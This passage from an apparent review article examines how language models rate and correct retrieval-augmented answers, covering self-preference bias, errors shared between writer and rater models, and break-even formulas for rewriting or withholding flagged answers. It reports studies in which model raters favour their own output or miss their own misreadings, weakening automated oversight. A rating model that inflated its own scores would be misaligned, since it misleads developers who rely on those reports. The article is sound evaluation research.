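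The Qwen check that Mulakkayala and colleagues ran approved 73% of the supported claims (t) but only 14% of the unsupported ones (f). The share of claims with support rose from 83% before the check to 96% among those it approved.

Lu and colleagues measured the gain from checking solutions for 37 open models on nine sets of problems. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own solutions, larger when it checked those of another model in the same family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. The more a wrong solution resembled what the checking model would have written, the more likely the model was to accept it.

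Some of the strongest models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. The researchers suspect that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by two older families. This is probably the best evidence for the redundancy argument, because today's leading models also reason at length before they answer. But counting phrases is a rough measure, and the study didn't involve source passages.

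The gain also depended on the task. Checks helped most on logic and mathematics problems, where an answer can be much easier to check than to produce, as with a Sudoku. They helped less on questions of fact, because a model needs much the same knowledge to recognise the right answer as to give it.

Faithfulness doesn't fit neatly into either group. The rater has the passage, so it doesn't need to remember the fact. If the writer added a price or merged details from two passages, comparing the claim with its source should be easier than writing the answer. If the writer misread a sentence in the source, the rater has to understand the same sentence, so checking is no easier than writing. The redundancy argument is therefore more plausible for misreadings than for additions.

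### Whether models catch their own errors

A model could learn something new by rereading its own text, even with the same passages, if it processes the text differently when it isn't in the middle of writing it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. The model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in the user's message, but stopped writing when it appeared in the model's own reply.

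Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message and 28% of those in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. Most of the problems were mathematical, and none of these models had been trained in long reasoning, as is now common. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start to on their own.

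This is encouraging for self-rating, because software like Ragas sends the finished answer back to the model as new input, which the model processes much as it would a user's text. But the models hadn't made most of the errors in this experiment themselves, and might never have. When Tsui put errors that the models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model that misunderstood a problem the first time usually misunderstood it again. These were errors in mathematics and factual knowledge, and a model with a source passage to consult might do better.

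Another way to separate writing from checking is to start a new session, in which the model sees the text but not the conversation that led to it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, added five errors to each, and had the same model review them in several ways:

| Review | Errors found | Findings that were real errors |
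|---|---|---|
| New session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

The new session did better than a second review in the old one, but not clearly better than a single review there. The first version of the paper reported an advantage over both, but Song withdrew the broader claim after finding that one set of records might not be unedited model output. The remaining records also lack the original output, so the numbers are not very reliable. As in Tsui's result, every kind of self-review missed most of the errors. The reviewer had no source documents to compare the text with, which makes the task harder than rating faithfulness.

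The experiment closest to rating RAG answers is in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026). It used 300 questions with passages that answered them. For each question, a language model changed one important fact wherever it appeared in the passages. For example, one passage reported that attendance in the WNBA, the US women's basketball league, rose 48% in Caitlin Clark's first season, and the altered version said 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote answers from the altered passages. Each model then rated all the answers against the original passages, without being told about the change.

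The main analysis covered the 275 questions whose alterations passed every quality check. Models caught the planted errors in their own answers 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two models did, on average, in the same answers. This was not a clear difference (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). When an answer simply repeated the altered fact, the raters caught the error 84.6% of the time, regardless of which model had written the answer.

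Self-rating found errors here, but the design made that likely. The writers correctly reported what the altered passages contained, and the raters caught the errors because they had different passages. The third premise was therefore false from the start. The study is good evidence that models aren't especially lenient towards their own factual errors, but it can't show whether a model that misreads a passage while writing will misread it again while rating.

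### Errors that two models share

The value of a rating depends on how often the rater makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose a system writes 1,000 claims and 100 are unsupported. An independent rater that misses 20% of the unsupported claims leaves 20, or 2% of all claims. A rater that shares the writer's misreadings and misses 80% leaves 80, or 8%. The second rater isn't completely redundant, since it finds a fifth of the errors, but a developer who expected 2% would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of four.

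A developer could easily underestimate how many errors the rater misses. The rater may miss only 20% of errors planted by someone else, but the errors that remain in the writing model's own answers may be harder to catch because they seemed right to a similar model. A realistic test has to use the writing model's own mistakes, which someone must first find by another method.

Using a different model to check an answer doesn't guarantee independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models,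 even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for scoring others. This inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake. A faithfulness rater can read the retrieved passage and so relies less on its memory, which may mean it shares fewer errors with the model that wrote the answer than these models shared with each other.

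Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the overlap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two raters wrongly accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one rater accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, and as much as 5% if the better rater makes only mistakes that the other also makes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 2.9%, and if the correlation is 0.26, both will accept 2.2%.

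Those two correlations come from their experiments with 15 open models, which judged the same true and false statements. The researchers extracted verdicts from the models' internal activity in two ways. With the first method, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With the second method, the correlation was also lower for different families, at 0.35 compared with 0.42, but the share was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A rater from a different family may be less accurate, which can cancel out the benefit of making different mistakes.

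This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that checks across model families help the most, but the two studies measured different things. Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge statements that neither had written, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. Lu and colleagues had models check solutions that models had written, which is closer to rating an answer. A rater from a different family is therefore still a sensible choice if it is accurate enough.

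Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without human labels. They give two models a pair of opposite statements, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. A developer could test faithfulness raters similarly by giving them a claim and its opposite with the same passage, as long as the passage doesn't contradict itself. The method can't detect raters that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

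Human raters also reread the same passages, so the second premise gives no reason to prefer them. They have an advantage only if they misread differently from the model that wrote the answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that they do. It compared how language models and "decision models", another kind of automatic judge, score against a rubric. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. But disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this, and so may unwritten conventions that no automatic judge could have known.

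### Giving the rater new evidence

The third premise fails most clearly when the rater has evidence that the writer lacked. Faggioli and colleagues argue that if software can collect this evidence for the rater, the system could probably collect it too. This reply is weaker for written answers, because the first search uses the user's question, before the claims exist. Once the model has written the claims, the rater can search for each one separately. It may find a source that the first search missed, or a passage that qualifies the claim.

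In the library example, the first search might find only the page with the usual hours. A rater that then searches for the claim about Saturday and includes the date may find the notice about the summer closure. If it also searches for the price of a printed page, it may find a price list that confirms the ten cents.

The extra search changes what the rating measures. New evidence helps the rater judge correctness and contextual truth, but not whether the model kept to the passages it had.

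## Whether models favour their own answers

A model that rates its own answer may repeat the misreading that caused an error. It may also show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants. If self-preference is strong, it inflates the scores, and a developer who compares several systems will tend to choose the one whose model also does the rating.

### Merit, leniency and noise

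Suppose a model rates 95% of its own claims as supported by the retrieved passages, and 85% of another model's. If the passages support exactly those claims, the model wrote better answers and its ratings show no bias. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out that some earlier studies compared such scores without an independent measure of quality, so the bias they reported could be a real difference in quality.

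A rater can also be too lenient with every model's answers. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.10 higher than another model when Haiku was the rater. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the rater, the difference was −0.02, which is effectively none. Most of the gap probably came from Haiku's general leniency rather than self-preference, because Sonnet found many more added claims in both models' answers. The test had only 30 cases.

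Noise in a model's ratings is hard to separate from self-preference. A model that can't tell which of two answers is better may choose almost at random, and so pick its own about half the time. When its own answer is the worse one, each of those choices looks like self-preference.

Researchers control for these problems in two main ways. Some compare how different raters judge the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), for example, compares the rank a model gives its own medical answer with the ranks other models give it. Other researchers compare a single rater's verdicts on equally good or bad answers by different authors.

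### An early test with retrieved passages

By 2024, several studies had reported that models favour their own answers when rating general quality. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested whether this also happens in RAG. They took 1,000 human-written passages from each of two question collections and had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B paraphrase them. Both models then rated the originals and the paraphrases from 1 to 5.

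When asked to rate quality, both models gave the paraphrases higher scores. When asked to rate how suitable a passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant preference, but LLaMA-2 still did. LLaMA-2's preference for its own paraphrases over the originals fell from 0.37 to 0.23 points on one collection but rose from 0.24 to 0.56 on the other, so the paper's title fits only one of the two models.

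The original bias may not have been self-preference either. In the quality ratings, GPT-3.5 scored LLaMA-2's paraphrases slightly higher than its own, so it may have preferred machine-written text in general. Both models are long out of date, and they rated passages rather than answers. The study is mostly of historical interest, as an early sign that the bias depends on what the model is asked to do.

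### Preferring a wrong answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answers were correct. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers call a model's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer is the correct one, and harmful if it is wrong and the other is right.

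The strongest models' self-preference was mostly legitimate. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem and only one of the two solutions was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, it did so 73% of the time. Both the 97% and the 86% are possible because the model was seldom the one in error. If a model always chose its own answer, and that answer was right in 97 of 100 pairs with only one correct answer, it would score 97% for legitimacy but misjudge all three remaining pairs.

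The 86% doesn't show that the model preferred those solutions because it had written them. A model's wrong answers are mostly to questions it finds hard, and its verdicts on hard questions may be poor whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the rater's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Their measure is

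Δ = s(own inferior answer) − s(another model's inferior answer)

where s is the probability that the rater chooses the answer over the same better one. If Δ is zero, authorship makes no difference.

They repeated four earlier experiments with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The average covers very different cases:

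| Rater and task | Chance of choosing its own inferior answer | Δ, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Some large models still had a substantial bias towards their own summaries, but GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

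The researchers attribute the 89.6% to the raters' uncertainty, but the control shows only that the raters would have chosen a wrong answer nearly as often if another model had written it. A rater that is confidently wrong would give the same result as one that is guessing.

It is also unclear whether longer reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when raters wrote out their reasoning at length before the verdict. Using the new control, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two models trained for long reasoning still favoured their own answers.

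### Verdicts on single answers

Most of these experiments had a model choose between two answers, whereas a faithfulness rater usually gives a verdict on one claim or sentence. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied verdicts of that kind in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had twelve models judge whether answers met individual criteria that software could check, such as containing no commas. They then divided the rate at which a model wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A model that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of the others' has a ratio of 1.5.

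On instruction-following, the ratio was above 1 for all but one model, but clearly above 1 for only two. On programming tests, it was clearly above 1 for most models and reached 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate rater on those tests, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it must have passed few failing answers, and a large ratio can come from a small number of errors. Overall, the bias was much weaker than when the same models compared two answers directly, but it persisted even when the criteria had objective answers.

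The researchers also used criteria for medical conversations, with a panel of models as the reference, and found that self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. The effect was larger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy, which is mildly encouraging for faithfulness ratings.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, found no detectable self-preference in a RAG system. Ten models answered 1,680 questions about a simulated retailer's records. Qwen3.6-Plus, one of the ten, rated all 16,800 answers, and two independent models rated them again. Relative to its scores for the other models, Qwen3.6-Plus scored its own answers 0.7 percentage points higher than one independent model did and 1.2 points lower than the other did. Because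 the direction of the difference depends on which independent model is used for comparison, there is little reason to suspect a real bias.

However, the task gave the rater little opportunity to favour its own answers. It had the correct answer, often just a number or a name, and only had to decide whether the two matched, so the result concerns correctness. Another model checked the answers against the retrieved evidence and found that the evidence supported 4,145 incorrect answers. A rater could therefore be fair about correctness and still be biased about faithfulness.

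### Evidence on faithfulness itself

Chen, Wei and colleagues measured self-preference in judgements of correctness, as did Choi and colleagues. Roytburg and colleagues measured it in judgements of correctness and general quality. Fewer studies have measured it in judgements of faithfulness, and they mostly find small or inconsistent effects.

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether a supplied document supported everything in an answer. They report that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average, but don't explain the calculation. In a rough check based on their published scores, self-rating adds about 2 percentage points after adjusting for each rater's strictness and each model's average score. This check uses only the three models that also served as raters, and the individual scores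 have margins of error of 2 to 3 points.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models, with scores from human annotators and from the models themselves. Their method predicts the rating r that a model gives an answer. In simplified form,

r = a + bh + g·own + f·family

Here h is the human score, "own" is 1 if the rater wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the rater's family wrote it. The term a measures the rater's general leniency, b measures how closely it follows the human scores, g measures its preference for its own answers, and f measures its preference for answers from other models in its family.

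Across six qualities, including helpfulness and faithfulness, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers (g was positive). Mistral Large favoured its own answers more strongly on faithfulness than on the other qualities, while Llama 3 8B rated the faithfulness of its own answers much too harshly. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) used the same kind of regression on six more recent raters and found a positive self-bias in five, significant in four, so the general tendency persists in newer models.

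Tamber and colleagues report a small case of a model not favouring its own answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, although two other raters found the fewest unfaithful answers in its output.

In an experiment by Selvam and Ghosh, models were about as good at catching planted errors in their own answers as in others'. The experiment also shows why a rater's leniency matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 6.0 percentage points more of the planted errors in its own answers than the other two raters did, but it also caught more than they did in GPT's and Grok's answers, so it was probably just stricter. Averaging over all three models largely cancels such differences.

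Another of their results is less reassuring. Among answers that avoided the planted error, models were 4.3 points less likely to flag an answer if it was their own (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 6.6). The researchers attribute this to their labels, which recorded only the planted errors, whereas the raters looked for any error. When people reviewed 25 flags that had seemed to be false alarms, they found none that clearly was. But if such flags are often right, a model that flags fewer of its own answers may be missing real errors that other models catch. The result is hard to interpret because most of the disputed flags concerned refusals or answers that noted conflicting evidence, but it does involve model errors that nobody planted.

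### Switching to another model family

A developer who wants to avoid self-preference should choose a rater from a different family, not just a different model. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude models also favoured other models in their own families, and Pombal and colleagues found a similar effect. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) used Claude to rate answers written by GPT-5.4, then used Gemini to rate them again to check that the result didn't depend on Claude.

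Having a different model rate the answers stops a model from directly raising its own score, but it doesn't necessarily make scores lower or more accurate. On the public questions in the study by Jacovi and colleagues, GPT-4o judged 71.7% of its own answers faithful, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 79.2% of the same answers faithful and Gemini 1.5 Pro 86.7%. A developer who replaced GPT-4o with either of the other raters would therefore have reported a higher score. The differences in strictness between raters were several times larger than any self-preference in these figures.

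A rater from a different model family can still make the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B accepted too many wrong answers from stronger models. Those models' answers were more similar to its own, but their mistakes may also have been harder to spot.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five raters from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Their panel included the model being evaluated, and a developer could leave that model out.

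### Missing an error without favouring it

A model can miss its own errors without favouring its own answers. Suppose a notice says that from March the library will close at 2 on Saturdays. In January, a model overlooks "from March" and writes that the library closes at 2 on Saturdays. When it checks the answer, it overlooks the same words again and rates the claim as faithful. It would give the same rating if another model had written the claim, so the mistake doesn't come from self-preference.

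Whether a study appears to find self-preference depends on its design. If researchers compare the model with other raters on the same answer, the others may catch an error the model misses, and the difference will look like self-preference. If they instead compare the model's verdicts on its own wrong answer and on another model's similar one, as Roytburg and colleagues did, they may find no difference. Both results would be accurate, but the first is more useful to a developer, because an unsupported claim that the model misses reaches the user whether or not self-preference is the cause.

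*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides evidence that models' general preference for their own output is distinct from their tendency to repeat their mistakes when checking answers. Models checking answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own answers than other models' answers, and on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. Repeating the original mistake can explain that difference, which a general preference for their own output can't fully explain.

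Favouritism and misreading also have different remedies. Disguising who wrote an answer, for example by paraphrasing it, might reduce favouritism, but the model would still misread the notice. A rater from another model family might read the notice correctly. A self-preference score near zero is therefore only weak evidence that a model can reliably rate its own answers.

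## When a second model lowers accuracy

A second model's rating can lower the accuracy of a system's answers only if the system uses the rating to rewrite, replace or withhold them. The effect then depends on how reliable the second model is and how good the original answers were.

### When repairs outweigh damage

Suppose that a share a of a system's draft answers is correct. A checker flags a share s of the wrong answers (its detection rate) and a share f of the correct ones (its false alarm rate), and the system rewrites every flagged answer. Rewriting fixes a flagged wrong answer with probability r and spoils a flagged correct one with probability h. The new accuracy is

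a + (1 − a)sr − afh

The second term adds the wrong answers the system catches and fixes, and the third subtracts the correct answers it flags and makes wrong. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use the same formula for models that revise their own answers, and *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) has a simpler version. The formula works equally well for single claims, and for faithfulness instead of correctness.

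Take a checker with s = 0.6 and f = 0.1, and a rewriting step with r = 0.5 and h = 0.3. For 1,000 answers, the results are:

| | Draft 70% correct | Draft 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 180 | 30 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 90 | 15 |
| Correct answers flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 21 | 28.5 |
| New accuracy | 76.9% | 93.65% |

The checker is equally good in both cases. The weaker system gains because it has 300 errors to fix. The stronger one has only 50, and 950 correct answers that the checker might flag by mistake. Accuracy falls whenever a is greater than

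sr / (sr + fh)

which is 0.30/0.33 here, or about 90.9%. With a false alarm rate of 2% instead of 10%, the break-even point would be 98%.

Repeating the check doesn't solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the accuracy that repeated correction approaches if the rates stay the same. In this example it is also 90.9%, so repeated correction would slowly raise the weaker system's accuracy towards that level and lower the stronger one's to it. The rates may also get worse. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62%.

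The rates also differ between writers, probably because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model that was 94% accurate corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while two weaker models corrected 27% and 29% of theirs. The DeepSeek model made few errors, so its rate is imprecise.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports results that fit the formula. Code by OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 improved when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed it, but Claude's code got worse when Codex reviewed it. Claude had the higher pass rate before any review, so its reviewer had fewer errors to find and more working code to break. The researchers caution that their design can't separate the effect of the models' roles from that of their different initial pass rates.

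But a weaker checker doesn't always do harm. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), criticism from a model that scored 40.0% on a mathematics competition raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60. The stronger model may have ignored bad advice, which would keep h low.

### Revising answers against retrieved passages

Li and Flanigan (2024) found in *RAC* that the same correction method could help weak drafts and harm strong ones. The method splits an answer into facts, corrects them using retrieved documents, and rewrites the answer. Llama 2 7B, a small and long-outdated model, wrote biographies with and without retrieved documents and then corrected them. The scores are the percentage of facts that GPT-3.5 judged to be supported by Wikipedia.

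| | Written without documents | Written with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 48.7 | 90.2 |
| After correcting every fact | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| After correcting only facts that failed a check | 50.4 | 90.7 |

Correcting every fact gave a score of about 80 regardless of the draft's quality, which greatly improved the weak drafts but made the strong ones worse. Checking first protected the correct facts in the strong drafts but left most of the errors in the weak ones. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate the drafts are before choosing a method.

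On questions about common misconceptions, three earlier correction methods lowered the score of GPT-3.5's retrieval-augmented answers from 67.2 to between 55.7 and 63.3. Li and Flanigan's method, when it checked answers before correcting them, raised the score to 70.4.

Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026), in *Return or Revise?*, ran a much larger test and counted the answers that revision corrected separately from those it made wrong. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25,870 questions from memory, then received five Wikipedia passages per question and could revise its answer. Across three search methods, revision corrected 9.3% to 13.4% of all answers and made 3.1% to 3.3% wrong. Accuracy rose from 47.4% to between 53.7% and 57.8%. Another model graded these answers. When a person graded a sample of 470, the net gain was 2.8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.6 to 6.1).

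These results also show that a break-even point for one set of questions may not apply to another. With one search method, revision fixed about 18% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6% of the correct ones, which would put the break-even point at about 73%. Yet on a set of trivia questions where 78.2% of the drafts were already correct, revision with the same method raised accuracy to 82.7%, fixing a third of the wrong answers and spoiling fewer than 4% of the correct ones. A developer therefore has to measure both rates on the kind of questions users will ask.

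The researchers also trained a model to predict when revision would help. Using it improved accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points over revising every answer, but it still accepted 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. It worked better when Llama wrote a new answer from the passages without seeing the draft, and the trained model chose between that answer and the draft. This was about 2 points more accurate than choosing between the draft and its revision, because the new answer was often right where the draft was wrong.

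### A strong writer and a weaker checker

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence with a recent model. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked each claim against passages from medical guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote any claim marked as refuted, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran each of four search settings three times, producing 1,920 final answers.

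They reviewed all 606 claims flagged in the first round, and a doctor confirmed the ones they considered real errors. Only 284 flags (47%) were justified. Another 235 flagged claims agreed with the guideline, and the rest followed another source or another version of the guideline.

Many of these flags concerned the same claim in different runs. Of 59 distinct errors, the system fixed 38 cleanly, so r was about 0.64. Of 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline, it turned 15 into errors, so h was about 0.20. It weakened another 17 until the checker stopped flagging them, which is safer but gives the reader less information.

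The researchers report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error. This figure counts errors that the checker was still flagging at the end, 35% of which came from the rewriting, but leaves out wrong claims that the checker had accepted. The doctor judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts, and the results suggest that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about one wrong claim for every four answers, so the final answers were much less reliable than the 1.7% implies.

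Still, the check probably helped. A rough calculation from these figures gives a net gain of 0.9 percentage points in the share of correct claims, which was about 95% before the check. Because the false alarm rate was only about 2%, the check would lower accuracy only if the initial share were higher, somewhere above 97%. About half of the checker's flags were wrong, mainly because there were so few errors to find.

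The researchers then had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 flagged claims again. It agreed with the checker on 234 of the 284 real errors, but on only 113 of the 235 claims that matched the guideline. Rewriting a claim only when both models flag it would prevent about half of these false alarms but miss 50 of the real errors.

### Better citations without better answers

A check can also improve an answer's citations without making the answer more correct. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a small classifier to discard statements that the cited passages don't support before a language model writes the final answer. Removing this check from a system using Llama 3 8B lowered the citation score from 77.7 to 68.9 but barely changed correctness, which was 41.63% with the check and 41.59% without it. Automatic citation scores often rely on similar classifiers, so part of the difference may reflect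 agreement between classifiers rather than better citations.

The full method also made answers to open-ended "how" and "why" questions less complete. Compared with simply asking Llama for an answer with citations, it raised the citation score from 38.3 to 59.1 but lowered the share of expected points covered from 12.8% to 10.6%. Strict requirements for support may have removed useful content as well as errors.

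The researchers also had Llama check its own statements, in place of the classifier, on a sample of 200 questions. The citation score was 73.0 with self-checking and 80.1 with the classifier. Correctness was about a point lower with self-checking, which could easily be noise in such a small sample.

### Claims checked against irrelevant evidence

A correct answer is at greater risk if the search returns passages that don't answer the question. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues give the example of a question about when the Golden State Warriors won their first basketball championship. The model had correctly answered 1947, but changed the answer to 2015 when given passages about the team's seasons from 2015 to 2018. When asked who wrote the film *The Terminal*, it replaced the correct name with that of a writer of *The Terminator* because the search had found passages about the wrong film.

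When the passages lacked the answer, revision made 16.5% to 21.1% of the correct drafts wrong, compared with 2.2% to 2.7% when at least three passages contained the answer. The search method that led to the most corrections overall also led to the highest rate of these errors when it failed to find the answer. Better search reduces this problem, but a system must also be able to leave an answer unchanged when the evidence is irrelevant.

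A model can also change a correct answer even when the evidence supports it. In another example, the model correctly named Anne Boleyn as the second wife of Henry VIII. The first passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its answer to Anne of Cleves.

Replacing a claim with a sentence from the source can be just as harmful. Mulakkayala and colleagues describe an answer about a restaurant with an unsupported claim that its ambiance was "classy and casual". Their system replaced the claim with a source sentence describing the menu as "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence is faithful to the source but unrelated to the ambiance, yet it counted as preserved content under the study's measures.

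### Models that revise their own answers

In 2023 and 2024, several studies found that models often failed to improve, or got worse, when they reconsidered their answers without outside help. Results with newer models are more positive. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers, without source documents or hints about which ones were wrong. Revision improved the models' average results on every test.

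| Model and task | Before | Fixed | Spoiled | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic formulas | 78.6% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, open-ended reasoning | 35.3% | 14.1% | 2.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, open-ended reasoning | 80.9% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 82.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |

As in Lu and colleagues' experiments, revision worked best on problems whose solutions are easy to check, which here were the logic formulas. Gemini 3 Pro gained little on the reasoning questions, at least partly because it had fewer errors to fix. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after revision in a word game. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so it wasn't using the second attempt to select which clues needed changing.

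Some of the gains in studies like this may not come from better answers. Chen, Qu and Wang point out that scoring software has to find the final answer in a model's text, and counts the answer as wrong if it can't, for example because the model ran out of space. A revision gives the model another chance to produce a readable answer, so the score can rise even if the model solved the problem the first time.

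To separate the two effects, they looked at cases where the software could read the answer both before and after revision. In five small tests with two very large models, revision had no net effect on accuracy in these cases, although overall scores rose by as much as 27.5 percentage points. In a larger set of tests, models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed their readable answers, while much smaller models changed them more often and frequently made them worse.

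The conclusion that self-correction usually lowers accuracy is therefore out of date, but the newer evidence doesn't support revising every answer. Current models can improve their answers when they have a reliable way to check them, and otherwise may change them very little. Most of this evidence comes from reasoning tasks without source passages, so it is only indirect evidence about checks of faithfulness.

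### Checkers that already know the answer

An experiment can make checking look far more effective than it is by giving the checker information that a real system wouldn't have. *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (Kumar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-verification was among the best methods tested, with about 90% accuracy on a set of factual claims. But in the method it describes, the model received the correct answer from the dataset along with its own answer and the retrieved documents, so it only had to compare the two answers. A user's question doesn't come with a correct answer, so developers can learn very little from this result about how well the method would work in practice.

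*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models only whether their first answer was right or wrong. Accuracy gains over ordinary self-reflection ranged from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 points for GPT-4o. The hint identified every wrong answer and never flagged a right one, which no real checker can do. Such experiments are useful for studying how well models can fix known errors, but their results don't predict how a working system would perform.

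### Withholding good answers

Instead of rewriting a flagged answer, a system can withhold it. Rewriting can't then introduce new errors, but every false alarm deprives a user of a correct answer. With the same checker as in the first example (s = 0.6 and f = 0.1), the outcomes are:

| Share of all answers | Draft 70% correct | Draft 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and shown | 63% | 85.5% |
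| Wrong and shown | 12% | 2% |
| Correct but withheld | 7% | 9.5% |
| Wrong and withheld | 18% | 3% |

For the stronger system, 97.7% of the answers that users see are now correct, up from 95%. But only 85.5% of all questions receive a correct answer, because about three quarters of the withheld answers were right. The first figure is a share of the answers shown and the second is a share of all questions, which is why *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that correcting and withholding can each raise accuracy "under different denominators". Withholding is worthwhile here only if showing a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as withholding a correct one. A wrong drug dose may be that harmful, but wrong opening hours for a library probably aren't.

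A faithfulness check may also reject a true answer for lack of evidence, as *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. In the library example, a checker would correctly reject the ten-cent printing price as unsupported, but the visitor would no longer learn the price.

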